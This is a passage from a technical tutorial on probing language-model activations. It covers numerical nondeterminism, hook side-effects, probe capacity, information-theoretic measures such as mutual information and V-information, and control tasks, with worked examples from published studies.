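Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. In He's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. For speed, GPU routines may add in a different order when the batch size changes. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that an input may give different results in a batch than alone, and that results can also differ between processors and PyTorch releases.

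These differences can change the text a model generates. Horace He gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When He switched to routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

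*Same Probe, Different Numbers* measured how far activations move when the batch size or number format changes. The experiments used bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Changing the batch size shifted the prompt activations of Gemma-3-4B by a median of 0.49% of their length, and converting the model from 32-bit to bfloat16 shifted them by a similar amount, 0.44%. On Llama and Qwen models, the shift was about eight times smaller in float16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision. But float16 cannot hold numbers above 65,504, and Gemma's activations exceeded that limit, which made most of the saved values unusable.

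These shifts changed the probes' outputs less often than the models' tokens. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered 0.14% of the probes' classifications on the prompt and 2.1% of the models' first generated tokens. By the twentieth token, 25% of the paired runs had different tokens. The score of a probe that chooses between two answers is usually some distance from the decision threshold, whereas a model choosing among about 100,000 tokens often gives two of the top tokens almost equal scores, so a small shift can change which one is chosen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the same explanation for changed tokens.

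Such a shift is a loading error only if the measurement caused the setting to change. A researcher who halves the batch size to make room for saved activations introduces a loading error, whereas a shift caused by a change in server traffic would have happened without the probe.

Quantisation is a larger change than rounding during the run, because it stores the weights themselves in fewer bits and so produces a slightly different model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* left quantised weights for later work, so its reassuring figures don't show that a probe trained on a full-precision model will work on the quantised version. Even a plain change of format can give different results depending on how it is done. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (2025) compares two copies of a model that were converted to the same 16-bit format by different routes and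 gave different logits.

Researchers also tend to read activations in one program and deploy the model in another, an inference engine built for speed. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider runs the model it promises, points out that deployments use varied software, custom routines and several types of GPU, so any comparison between them has to allow for harmless variation. Horace He compared the program that trained a model with the one that generated its text. The KL divergence between them, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. After he made the two programs' arithmetic identical, it was exactly 0.

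### Libraries that rewrite the weights

Some libraries change a model's weights before the researcher reads any activations, to make them easier to interpret. Older versions of TransformerLens did this by default. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes one of these changes, which subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream. In many models, the next layer starts by subtracting the activation's mean anyway, so the model's predictions stay the same apart from rounding.

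Rewriting the model does change its activations. In the earlier example, subtracting the mean of 6 turns (3, 5, 10) into (−3, −1, 4). A linear probe that adds up the three numbers would get 18 from the original model and 0 from the rewritten one. A probe trained on one version can therefore fail on the other, although both versions produce the same text. The rewriting happens in place, and the only way to undo it is to reload the model.

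Rounding can make the differences larger in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token to a few of its sub-networks. If a small error changes which sub-networks are selected, the token goes through different weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the logits of the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in 16-bit arithmetic. The guide recommends leaving the weights unchanged or using higher precision.

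Dumas criticises TransformerLens for rebuilding each type of model in its own code, which can introduce small differences from the original. Dumas's library instead wraps the original code and gives the layers uniform names. The criticism applies mainly to older code, because since version 3 TransformerLens has kept the original weights unless the user asks it to rewrite them.

### Questions added to the text

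A researcher may add a question to a text, such as "Is this statement true?", and read the activation at the question's last token instead of reading the text's activations directly. The question is part of the measuring procedure, and the model processes it like any other text.

Most models that generate text use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The software enforces this by adding minus infinity to the attention score of every later token, which makes its weight zero. Suppose a question is added after a 20-token statement. In the first layer, the activations at positions 1 to 20 depend only on the statement. Each later layer computes its activations at these positions from the previous layer's activations at the same positions, so they can't depend on the question either. Adding the question therefore doesn't change the activations at these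 positions, apart from rounding differences if the longer text changes the order of the additions.

Positions 21 to 28 exist only because of the question, and their activations depend on both the statement and the question. A probe at position 28 measures how the model represents the statement when it is about to answer a question on it, which may differ from how it represents the statement otherwise. This is a legitimate thing to measure, provided the researcher doesn't present it as the model's representation of the statement without the question. The question also influences any text the model generates after it. To avoid this, the researcher can ask the question in a copy of the run and let the original continue without it.

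This protection for earlier activations has exceptions. Encoder models such as BERT let every token attend to every other, so an added question changes the whole text's activations. In Hugging Face's software, the setting `is_causal=False` can switch a generating model to this mode. A user might also cause the same problem by mistake, by marking allowed tokens with 1 and forbidden ones with 0 in the mask. The software adds these numbers to the attention scores, and adding 0 leaves a forbidden token's score unchanged, so the mask excludes nothing. Text placed before the statement, such as an instruction, can affect all later activations even when the mask is correct.

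### Comparing runs with and without the hook

A probe may score well despite any of these faults, so you can't detect them from its accuracy. A better test is the one a technician uses on a chain of amplifiers, which is to attach the instrument and see whether the output changes.

1. Switch off random steps that belong to training, such as dropout, which sets some activations to zero. Fix the inputs, the batch, the precision, the attention routine and the hardware.
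2. Run the inputs several times without the hook and save the logits.
3. Attach the hook, run the same inputs and save the logits again.
4. Remove the hook and run the inputs once more, to check that it left nothing behind.
5. Compare the logits bit by bit. If they are all identical, the hook had no effect on the outputs for these inputs.
6. If they differ, calculate the relative difference and the KL divergence for each input. Compare the runs with the hook to the plain runs, and the plain runs to each other.

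The relative difference is the length of the vector of changes divided by the length of the original logits. For the KL divergence, each set of logits first becomes a set of probabilities: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide by the total. If p is a token's probability without the hook and q its probability with it, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of

p × ln(p / q)

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens, and a plain run gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table compares other runs with this one.

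| Run | Logits | Relative difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, in a different batch | 2.001, 1, 0 | 0.045% | 0.0000001 |
| Hook that copies | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hook that edits in place | 2.1, 1, 0 | 4.5% | 0.0011 |
| Library that centres the logits | 1, 0, −1 | 77% | 0 |

The faulty hook raises the first token's probability from 66.5% to 68.7%. The model would still choose the same token, so comparing only the generated text would miss the fault. The relative difference is 100 times as large as between the plain runs, and the KL divergence is about 10,000 times as large, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change in the logits.

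Centring the logits causes by far the largest relative difference but does not change the probabilities, because subtracting the same number from every logit cancels out. TransformerLens has an option that does this, and *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* notes that it changes the logits but not the log probabilities. Both the relative difference and the change in probabilities are therefore worth calculating.

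The choice of plain runs matters as much as the choice of measure. The faulty hook's KL divergence of 0.0011 is about the same as the divergence He found between two programs running the same model, so a researcher who compared a hooked run in one program with a plain run in another could dismiss the fault as normal variation. With the same program and a fixed batch, plain runs should match exactly, and even a much smaller fault would stand out. A live server needs a separate test with varying batches, because a slow hook might change how the server groups requests even if it does no harm in a fixed batch.

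If a difference remains unexplained, TransformerLens developers recommend repeating both runs in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits instead of 7. A difference caused by rounding shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug stays roughly the same size. To find where a difference begins, they compare the activations layer by layer until the first mismatch.

A hook can change activations without changing the model's outputs, because a later layer can cancel the change. To rule this out, a researcher can put a second copying hook on a later layer and check whether its readings change when the first hook is attached, as in the second-probe test for oscilloscopes.

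## Choosing how powerful the probe may be

When a hook passes these checks, the saved activations are the model's own and no probe trained on them can alter them, but different probes can still give very different readings. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) made artificial activations of 64 numbers that encoded two features, a and b, each either +1 or −1. The probe had to report whether a and b were equal. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of the numbers, was right 100% of the time.

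The linear probe fails because no weighted sum of the two features is high when both are +1 or both are −1, and low when they differ. The product a × b is +1 exactly when the features are equal, so one multiplication solves the task.

Both probes here read identical activations, so the discrepancy between them is instrument bias, not loading error. With loading error, two voltmeters can disagree about one circuit because each lowers the voltage by a different amount. Which probe's reading is biased depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If the question is whether the activations determine the answer, they do, and the linear probe missed it. If the question is whether the model had already compared a with b, the 100% is misleading, because the other probe made the comparison itself.

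### Linear, low-rank, multilayer and attention probes

If a linear probe does well, the property is available in a form that needs almost no further computation. To sort words into 17 parts of speech from an activation of 4,096 numbers, the probe computes 17 weighted sums, so it has 17 × 4,096 = 69,632 weights. A low-rank version first reduces the activation to a few numbers, such as four, then computes the 17 scores from those. This version has 16,452 weights and tests how few directions in the activation are enough to tell the parts of speech apart.

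Low rank can limit a quadratic probe in a similar way. A full quadratic probe has a separate coefficient for every pair of numbers in the activation, whereas the smallest low-rank one multiplies two weighted sums. A multilayer probe is a small neural network. It computes many weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the results, sometimes repeating these steps. With enough of these intermediate sums, it can approximate practically any function.

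These probes read one activation at a time, but a text has one for every token. The usual solution is to average them or take the last one. An attention probe learns which tokens matter. The version in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) has two trained vectors. One scores each token's relevance, and the other scores the evidence the token provides. The probe raises e to the power of each relevance score, divides each result by their total to get weights, and uses those weights to average the evidence scores.

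Suppose one token in a text of 100 has an evidence score of 10 and the rest have 0. Plain averaging gives 0.1. If the relevant token has a relevance score of 5 and the others 0, its weight is 148 / (148 + 99), or 60%, and the attention probe gives 6. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same token gets a weight of only 1.5%, so the probe gives 0.15. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a variant that avoids this dilution by taking the highest evidence score instead of an average. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that pooling helps because each activation contains some of the earlier context, but in compressed form, and reading the whole sequence recovers information that no single position keeps.

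The table compares the probes for reading a yes-or-no property from an activation of 4,096 numbers. It includes constant terms only for the full quadratic probe.

| Probe | Question it answers | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Can a weighted sum read the property? | 4,096 |
| Low-rank quadratic | Does the property depend on a product of two weighted sums? | 8,192 |
| Attention, one head | Is there evidence in some of the tokens, and in which? | 8,192 |
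| Multilayer, 512 hidden units | Can a small network compute the property from the activation? | 2.1 million |
| Full quadratic | Does the property depend on any pairs of numbers? | 8.4 million |

A more powerful probe does not always give a higher reading. Lee and Kondor tested whether probes could detect whether a subject and verb agree in number, which depends on the product of a feature of the subject and a feature of the verb. They reduced the two words' activations to 60 scores. On Pythia-410M, a small language model, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.755. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The low-rank quadratic probe reached 0.955, but the full quadratic probe reached 0.872, even though it can represent the low-rank one exactly. The full probe had about 1,900 coefficients to fit, compared with fewer than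 200 for the low-rank probe, and it had memorised its training examples almost perfectly.

Attention probes can fail in the same way, because they have to learn which tokens to weight as well as which features to detect. In one set of tests in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe did consistently worse than a linear probe that averaged over the tokens, though the two were about equal on ordinary activations from a single model.

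Chance and training data also affect a probe's reading, even when the model stays the same. Google's researchers found that nonlinear probes vary a lot with their random starting values, so they trained many and kept the best. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead averages the scores of three attention probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam from ten or fewer spam examples. Using 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than only as many as there were spam examples, raised the best probes' AUC by 0.045 on average.

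Lee and Kondor also give a reason to prefer some nonlinear probes to others. They prove that if two models compute the same output scores from their last layers, then under mild conditions their last-layer activations differ only by a change of coordinates. Neither set of coordinates is more correct, so a family of probes should be able to give the same readings in both. Among families that have a fixed number of coefficients and contain the sum of any two of their probes, only polynomials up to a chosen degree can do this. Linear probes are the degree 1 case.

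A probe restricted to a few products of individual numbers does not survive a change of coordinates. In one test, when Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates but kept the 50 products that such a probe had used, its predictions became far worse than always guessing the average. Multilayer probes of a fixed width do survive the change, and the theorem excludes them only because adding two of them takes a wider network. The proof covers the last layer, and earlier layers may behave differently.

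### The argument for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against the usual preference for simple probes. They start from entropy, the average uncertainty about a label, in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. The parts of speech in their English data have 3.61 bits, since there are 16 of them and some are much more common than others. Call the label T and the activation R. Knowing R lowers the uncertainty from H(T) to H(T | R), and the difference is their mutual information:

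I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that would take the true probability of every label given every activation. A probe provides estimates of these probabilities. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. No estimate can do better on average than the true probabilities, so on enough fresh data the loss is at least H(T | R), and therefore

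I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

Their best English probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits. A weak probe with a loss of 1 bit would have given a lower limit of 2.61 bits, which is also valid but less useful. If probing means estimating mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complicated it is. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) adopts this criterion.

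The argument has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. It follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that for any function f and any input S,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

For example, let S be a whole number from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and let T be whether S is even. S carries 1 bit about T. Multiplying S by 10 keeps that bit, because dividing by 10 recovers the number. Recording only whether S is above 2 loses it. No operation on S can produce more than 1 bit about T.

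Now let S be a sentence and f the model.

1. The sentence determines the activations, so by the inequality they carry no more information about T than the sentence does.
2. Assume that no two sentences give exactly the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a coincidence between vectors of real numbers is vanishingly unlikely. (They ignore rounding.)
3. Some function then turns the activations back into the sentence, even if nobody knows how to compute it.
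4. Applied to that function, the inequality shows that the sentence carries no more information than the activations.
5. The two amounts are therefore equal.

A perfect probe would get the same reading from BERT's activations as from the bare text. It would also get that reading from a network with random weights, as long as different sentences still gave different activations. The result would be a fact about English: how far sentences determine their parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that, under their definition, looking for syntax in BERT's activations is "nonsensical".

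Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. For each of eleven languages, they trained 50 multilayer probes on BERT and kept the best, then did the same with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations identify the word as well as its context, so they can't carry less information than fastText's vectors. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The probes had failed to extract information that was certainly there, so the result depends on how easily a probe can extract information, even when the researcher tries to measure only how much there is.

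### Information that a given reader can use

Several researchers replied that they had always wanted to measure ease of extraction. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that giving every sentence a unique serial number preserves as much mutual information as BERT does, but is useless for identifying parts of speech. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, similarly argue that a mathematics problem with one correct answer already determines that answer, so mutual information can't distinguish a model that has solved the problem from one that has only read it.

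Pimentel and colleagues concede that a model may make information easier to extract, but object that nobody had defined "easier" properly. Counting a probe's layers won't do, since a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. They mention one possible exception, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who define information relative to a set of permitted readers, V. The set could be all linear probes, for instance. Let H_V(T | R) be the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve with the activation, and H_V(T) the lowest without it. The V-information is

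I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

In Lee and Kondor's task, where a and b are equal half the time, T has 1 bit of entropy. A linear reader can do no better than give both answers a probability of one half, so the V-information for linear readers is 0 bits. For quadratic readers, it is 1 bit. If the model's next layer calculates a × b and includes it in its output, the mutual information stays at 1 bit, but the V-information for linear readers rises from 0 to 1 bit. V-information is suitable for measuring the work a model has done because the data-processing inequality does not hold for it. Xu and colleagues compare such computation to decrypting a message, which adds no mutual information but makes the message readable.

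When V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of an estimate made from a finite sample, and this limit gets looser as V becomes more complex. V-information is therefore easier to estimate accurately when V is small, but a small V may miss relationships that a larger one would find.

The theory of V-information doesn't specify which V to use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, to be made on grounds outside the theory. They also extended V-information to measure what a deeper layer adds to the input layer. One probe gets both layers, another gets the input layer with zeros in place of the deeper layer, and the researcher subtracts the second score from the first. In an ordinary comparison on ELMo, an older language model, part-of-speech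 information fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. With the new method it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so much of the apparent loss was information about the word's identity, which the input layer already provides.

V-information is still in use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) builds on it to compare the representations of different models.

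### Three parts of a probe's loss

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the quantities in Pimentel and colleagues' argument to show where a probe's loss comes from:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The KL term is the divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's estimates, so it measures the probe's own error. The label entropy H(T) is the same for every probe and every layer. A low loss can therefore come from an informative activation, a good probe or both.

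Suppose H(T) is 3.61 bits. One layer carries 3.5 bits of information and its probe has an error of 0.5 bits. Another layer carries 3.2 bits and its probe has an error of 0.2 bits. Both losses are 0.61 bits, so a researcher who saw only the losses would conclude that the layers were equally informative. The formula shows why the losses can match, but researchers can't use it to separate the mutual information from the error, because both are unknown in practice. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend comparing the loss with a control, such as a task with random labels.

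The two camps disagree about the direction of the bias because they are measuring different things. One camp wants to measure the mutual information. The KL term in the formula is the probe's error, and it can't be negative, so given enough fresh test data a probe never overstates the mutual information. It understates it by the size of that error, which is larger for a weaker probe. The other camp wants to measure what the model has already worked out. A strong probe overstates this, because the mutual information includes everything the probe could work out from the input for itself.

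The best argument for simple probes, such as linear ones, is that they can calculate little themselves, so a positive result is hard to attribute to the probe. Alain and Bengio had another reason to use linear probes on image classifiers. The last layer of these networks is a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to make the categories linearly separable. That reason doesn't extend to every property. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites an objection by Saphra and Lopez that most networks are not trained to make linguistic properties linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect them to be.

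A negative result from a simple probe is much weaker evidence than a positive one. As Barez and colleagues note, low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe isn't expressive enough. Both explanations applied to a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Multilayer probes could read whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes could not. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player is, much as equality depends on both a and b. The model did represent the board, but not as black and white, so linear probes failed with those labels.

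### A limit on what a probe can memorise

If the activations contain no information about the labels, a probe can succeed on its training data only by storing the labels in its weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, calculated how well such a probe could do. They assume that the N labels are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the probe's trained weights can hold at most P bits.

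1. N fair coin flips have N bits of entropy.
2. The probe's predictions can carry at most P bits about the labels, so someone who sees all the predictions is still uncertain by at least N − P bits, or 1 − P/N per label.
3. If a prediction is right with probability a, the remaining uncertainty about its label is at most h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). The average accuracy a must therefore satisfy h(a) ≥ 1 − P/N.
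4. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, gives h(a) ≤ 1 − (2 / ln 2)(a − ½)². Combining the two and solving for a gives

expected training accuracy ≤ ½ + √(0.347 × P / N)

where 0.347 is half the natural logarithm of 2.

For a linear probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, P is at most 65,536. If the probe is trained on a million labels, P/N is 0.0655 and the limit is 0.5 + √0.0227, or 65%. Storing 65,536 of the labels and guessing the rest would give only 53%, but more efficient codes can get closer to the limit. A training accuracy of 90% would mean that at least one assumption was false, most likely the one about the activations.

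With 20,000 labels, the same formula gives a limit of 157%, which rules out nothing. The limit reaches 100% when P/N is 0.72, which for 20,000 labels means about 900 16-bit weights. Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 training examples for their logic puzzles, and a linear probe on the 7-billion-parameter models they studied has several times 900 weights. Training probably doesn't use every stored bit, but they did not measure how many it uses.

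They also tested the probe on a model with random weights. On true-or-false puzzles about who lives in which house, the probe scored 51–54% on the random model and 60–81% on the trained one. They conclude that the probe can't solve the tasks by itself. On one set of four-choice logic problems, however, it scored 35–57% on the random model, above the 25% expected from guessing. It scored much higher on the trained model (89–100%), but part of that score could come from the probe itself. The probe also included a small trainable change to the model's input layer. This alters the activations, so it could also cause loading error, which the limit on memorising does not address.

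More importantly, real labels follow patterns, unlike coin flips, and a probe can learn a pattern with few bits. Lee and Kondor's quadratic probe needs only one product to label any number of examples correctly, including new ones. The limit can rule out memorising, but not a probe that calculates the property from other information in the activations.

### Reporting accuracy across a range of capacities

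In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues stop looking for a single right capacity. Choosing probes only for accuracy brings back the problem of the data-processing inequality. Choosing them only for simplicity is also a problem, because word identities then become the best representation for predicting parts of speech. Most words usually have the same part of speech wherever they appear, and a very simple probe can't use much else. The paper proposes training many probes and keeping those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. On a plot of accuracy against simplicity, these probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier.

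The method needs a measure of the probe's capacity. For linear probes, the paper uses the rank of the weight matrix and also its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size that can be penalised during training. For multilayer probes, it shuffles the labels and records how accurately each probe can memorise them. This test works for any kind of probe and measures what the probe can do in practice, which the number of weights may not reflect.

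The curves for part-of-speech tagging showed no advantage for BERT. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText's vectors and plain word identities beat it at every nuclear norm. The task was too easy, since looking each word up in a dictionary made from the training data was 72–87% accurate across the five languages. Pimentel and colleagues then tried full parsing, in which the probe must work out which word each word depends on. They summarised each curve by the area under it, though they advise against publishing the area without the curve. In English, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and random vectors 0.39. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

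A researcher can apply the method to any set of saved activations.

1. Fix the activations, the labels and the held-out test set, so that only the probe varies.
2. Train linear probes of rank 1, 2, 4 and so on up to full rank, then multilayer probes of increasing width. Use several random starting points for each, and choose settings such as the learning rate on separate validation data.
3. Train each probe again on shuffled labels and record its training accuracy as its capacity.
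4. Plot held-out accuracy against capacity, with one curve for each layer and others for the input embeddings and a copy of the model with random weights.
5. Publish the curves, including the spread between random starting points.

Training time can also distort the curve. Zhu and Rudzicz tried over 10,000 configurations and found that stopping training before about 24,000 steps could make probes worse, while training for much longer helped little. Smaller probes were usually better by their criteria.

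If a probe's accuracy is high at low capacity and stays flat as capacity grows, the property is easy to read, and the choice of probe hardly matters. If accuracy rises suddenly, the capacity where it rises shows how much computation is still needed to read the property. Lee and Kondor tested this with artificial tasks, each designed to require a polynomial of a given degree, from 2 to 8. Every probe one degree too low scored at chance, and every probe of the right degree scored at least 98.5%. On a real model, the accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether a rise at high capacity comes from the model's encoding or from the probe's own calculation. A fall at high capacity usually means overfitting, which more training data may fix.

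A technician can get closer to the undisturbed voltage by using voltmeters with higher resistance. Researchers studying a model can't rely on increasing a probe's capacity in the same way, because with unlimited capacity and data the reading approaches what the input itself determines. This matters little for a safety monitor, whose users want to catch harmful requests. They can choose whichever probe does that best on new data at an acceptable cost, even if the probe does some of the computation itself.

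## Running controls to find what the probe contributes

A researcher can measure what a probe contributes by training it on a task the model can't have learned, such as predicting random labels. This is like touching a voltmeter's two leads together to find its offset. If the probe still scores well, it has learned the task by itself. A researcher can also keep the real labels and replace the activations, for instance with those of an untrained network. These controls test for bias in the probe, so they don't replace freezing the model and checking the hook.

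### Random labels for each word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced such a test for probes that label each word in a sentence. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using about 40,000 training sentences and activations from ELMo's first contextual layer.

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random. Common tags come up more often, as they do in the real data.
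2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. The word "run" might always count as a preposition.
3. Train a second probe of the same design on the same activations, with the random tags as labels.
4. Test it on held-out sentences. This score is the control accuracy.
5. Subtract the control accuracy from the accuracy on real parts of speech. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

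With one random tag per word, a probe can succeed by recognising the word from its activation and recalling the tag. Its maximum score is the share of test words it saw in training, plus its correct guesses on the rest. If 95% of the test words had appeared in training and it guessed a tenth of the rest correctly, its maximum would be 95.5%. If each occurrence of a word had its own random tag instead, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and every probe would pass the test.

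| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The first two probes predict parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with a hidden layer memorises far better. Its 0.1-point advantage on parts of speech may therefore come from the probe's own learning. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 points on the control task, so the real task didn't need most of the capacity.

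The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. An ELMo activation has 1,024 numbers, so the 10-unit probe and the rank-10 linear probe both have 10,690 weights, excluding constant terms. The only difference is that the 10-unit probe sets negative intermediate sums to zero. That step raises control accuracy from 64.0% to 80.6%, which is higher than the control accuracy of the full linear probe, which has 46,080 weights.

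Dropout was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of the hidden-layer probes on this task. A likely reason is that dropout discourages a probe from learning quirks of the training sentences that don't carry over to new ones. A memorised list of words and tags still works on the test sentences, because the same words appear there with the same tags. Penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences both worked better, but only within narrow ranges of settings.

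The larger probe also made different mistakes. It often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe read separate signals for plurals and for names, then combined them itself.

The most selective probe can miss information that a less selective one finds. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find which word each word depends on. For the control, they randomly gave each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using products of their activations, had a better selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real links. It apparently couldn't extract some of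 the syntax in ELMo's activations.

### A reversed ranking of two layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes read parts of speech better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did too, with accuracies of 97.2% and 96.6%. But selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 for the first. This reversal comes almost entirely from control accuracy, which fell by 6.0 points between the layers, while real accuracy fell by only 0.6.

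The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can probably recognise the word more easily there. The word is a strong clue to its part of speech, which could explain the first layer's small lead even if that layer represents grammar no better. Hewitt's blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019), says the result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, and "merely reopens the question".

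### Why selectivity is not a corrected accuracy

Selectivity for the same ELMo activations is 26.0, 16.6 or 4.5, depending on the probe. A valid correction should give the same answer with different instruments, as the divider formula does when it recovers 12 V from two different voltmeters. So although selectivity is a difference, it is not the true reading with the probe's share subtracted.

Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise when memorising is the only way to get the labels right. On the real task, the same probe may learn a simple rule from the activations and memorise very little. A score of 92.8% on random tags therefore doesn't mean that 92.8 points of the real score came from memorisation.

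The subtraction can give a negative result. On an untrained network, Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe found 86.5% of the links between words but had a selectivity of −9.0, because the random rules were easier to learn than real syntax. Selectivity therefore can't be read as the amount of information about syntax in the activations, which is never below zero.

Control accuracy also depends on the model, because the probe has to identify the word from the activation. The probe's contribution is therefore more like the error from a meter's input bias current, which varies with the source resistance, than an offset that is the same for every circuit.

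Zhu and Rudzicz worked out what the subtraction leaves when the researcher uses loss instead of accuracy:

control loss − real loss = I(T; R) + KL(control) − KL(real) + constant

As before, I(T; R) is the mutual information and each KL term is a probe's own error. The errors would cancel if they were equal, but nobody can compute either one. The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This doesn't hold for Hewitt and Liang's control, because the activation identifies the word, and the word determines the tag once the tags are fixed. Otherwise, their probes could not have predicted 92.8% of the random tags in new sentences.

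Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between probes with similar accuracy on the real task, or for identifying a probe that could have reached its score by memorising.

### Untrained networks

A researcher can keep the real labels and run the same input through a copy of the model with random weights. This copy has learned nothing, but it still passes on much of its input. In Alain and Bengio's digit-recognition network, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% before any training, and the largest improvement came from the first step that sets negative numbers to zero. Probes on the trained network have to beat the untrained network's score before any of their accuracy can be attributed to training.

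*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) tested this control on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. With all the labelled data, a probe on the first layer of an untrained LSTM got 93.7% of parts of speech right, against 96.7% for an LSTM trained as a language model on 63 million sentences. With 1% of the labelled data, the scores fell to 74.5% and 94.8%, so the probe on the untrained network did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag, which scored 81.8%.

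Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with enough data, the probe was identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To check, they trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from a single activation. These probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one, so better access to neighbouring words can't explain the trained language model's higher part-of-speech tagging score.

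The amount of probe training data can therefore determine whether this control shows a difference, and so can the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe scored 97.0% on ELMo's second contextual layer and 97.1% on a version with random weights above the word embeddings, so accuracy alone gives no sign that the trained layer had learned anything about parts of speech. The probe's selectivity, however, was 8.8 on the trained layer and 1.6 on the random version. This suggests that the probe had less access to word identity in the trained layer and needed other information to reach the same accuracy.

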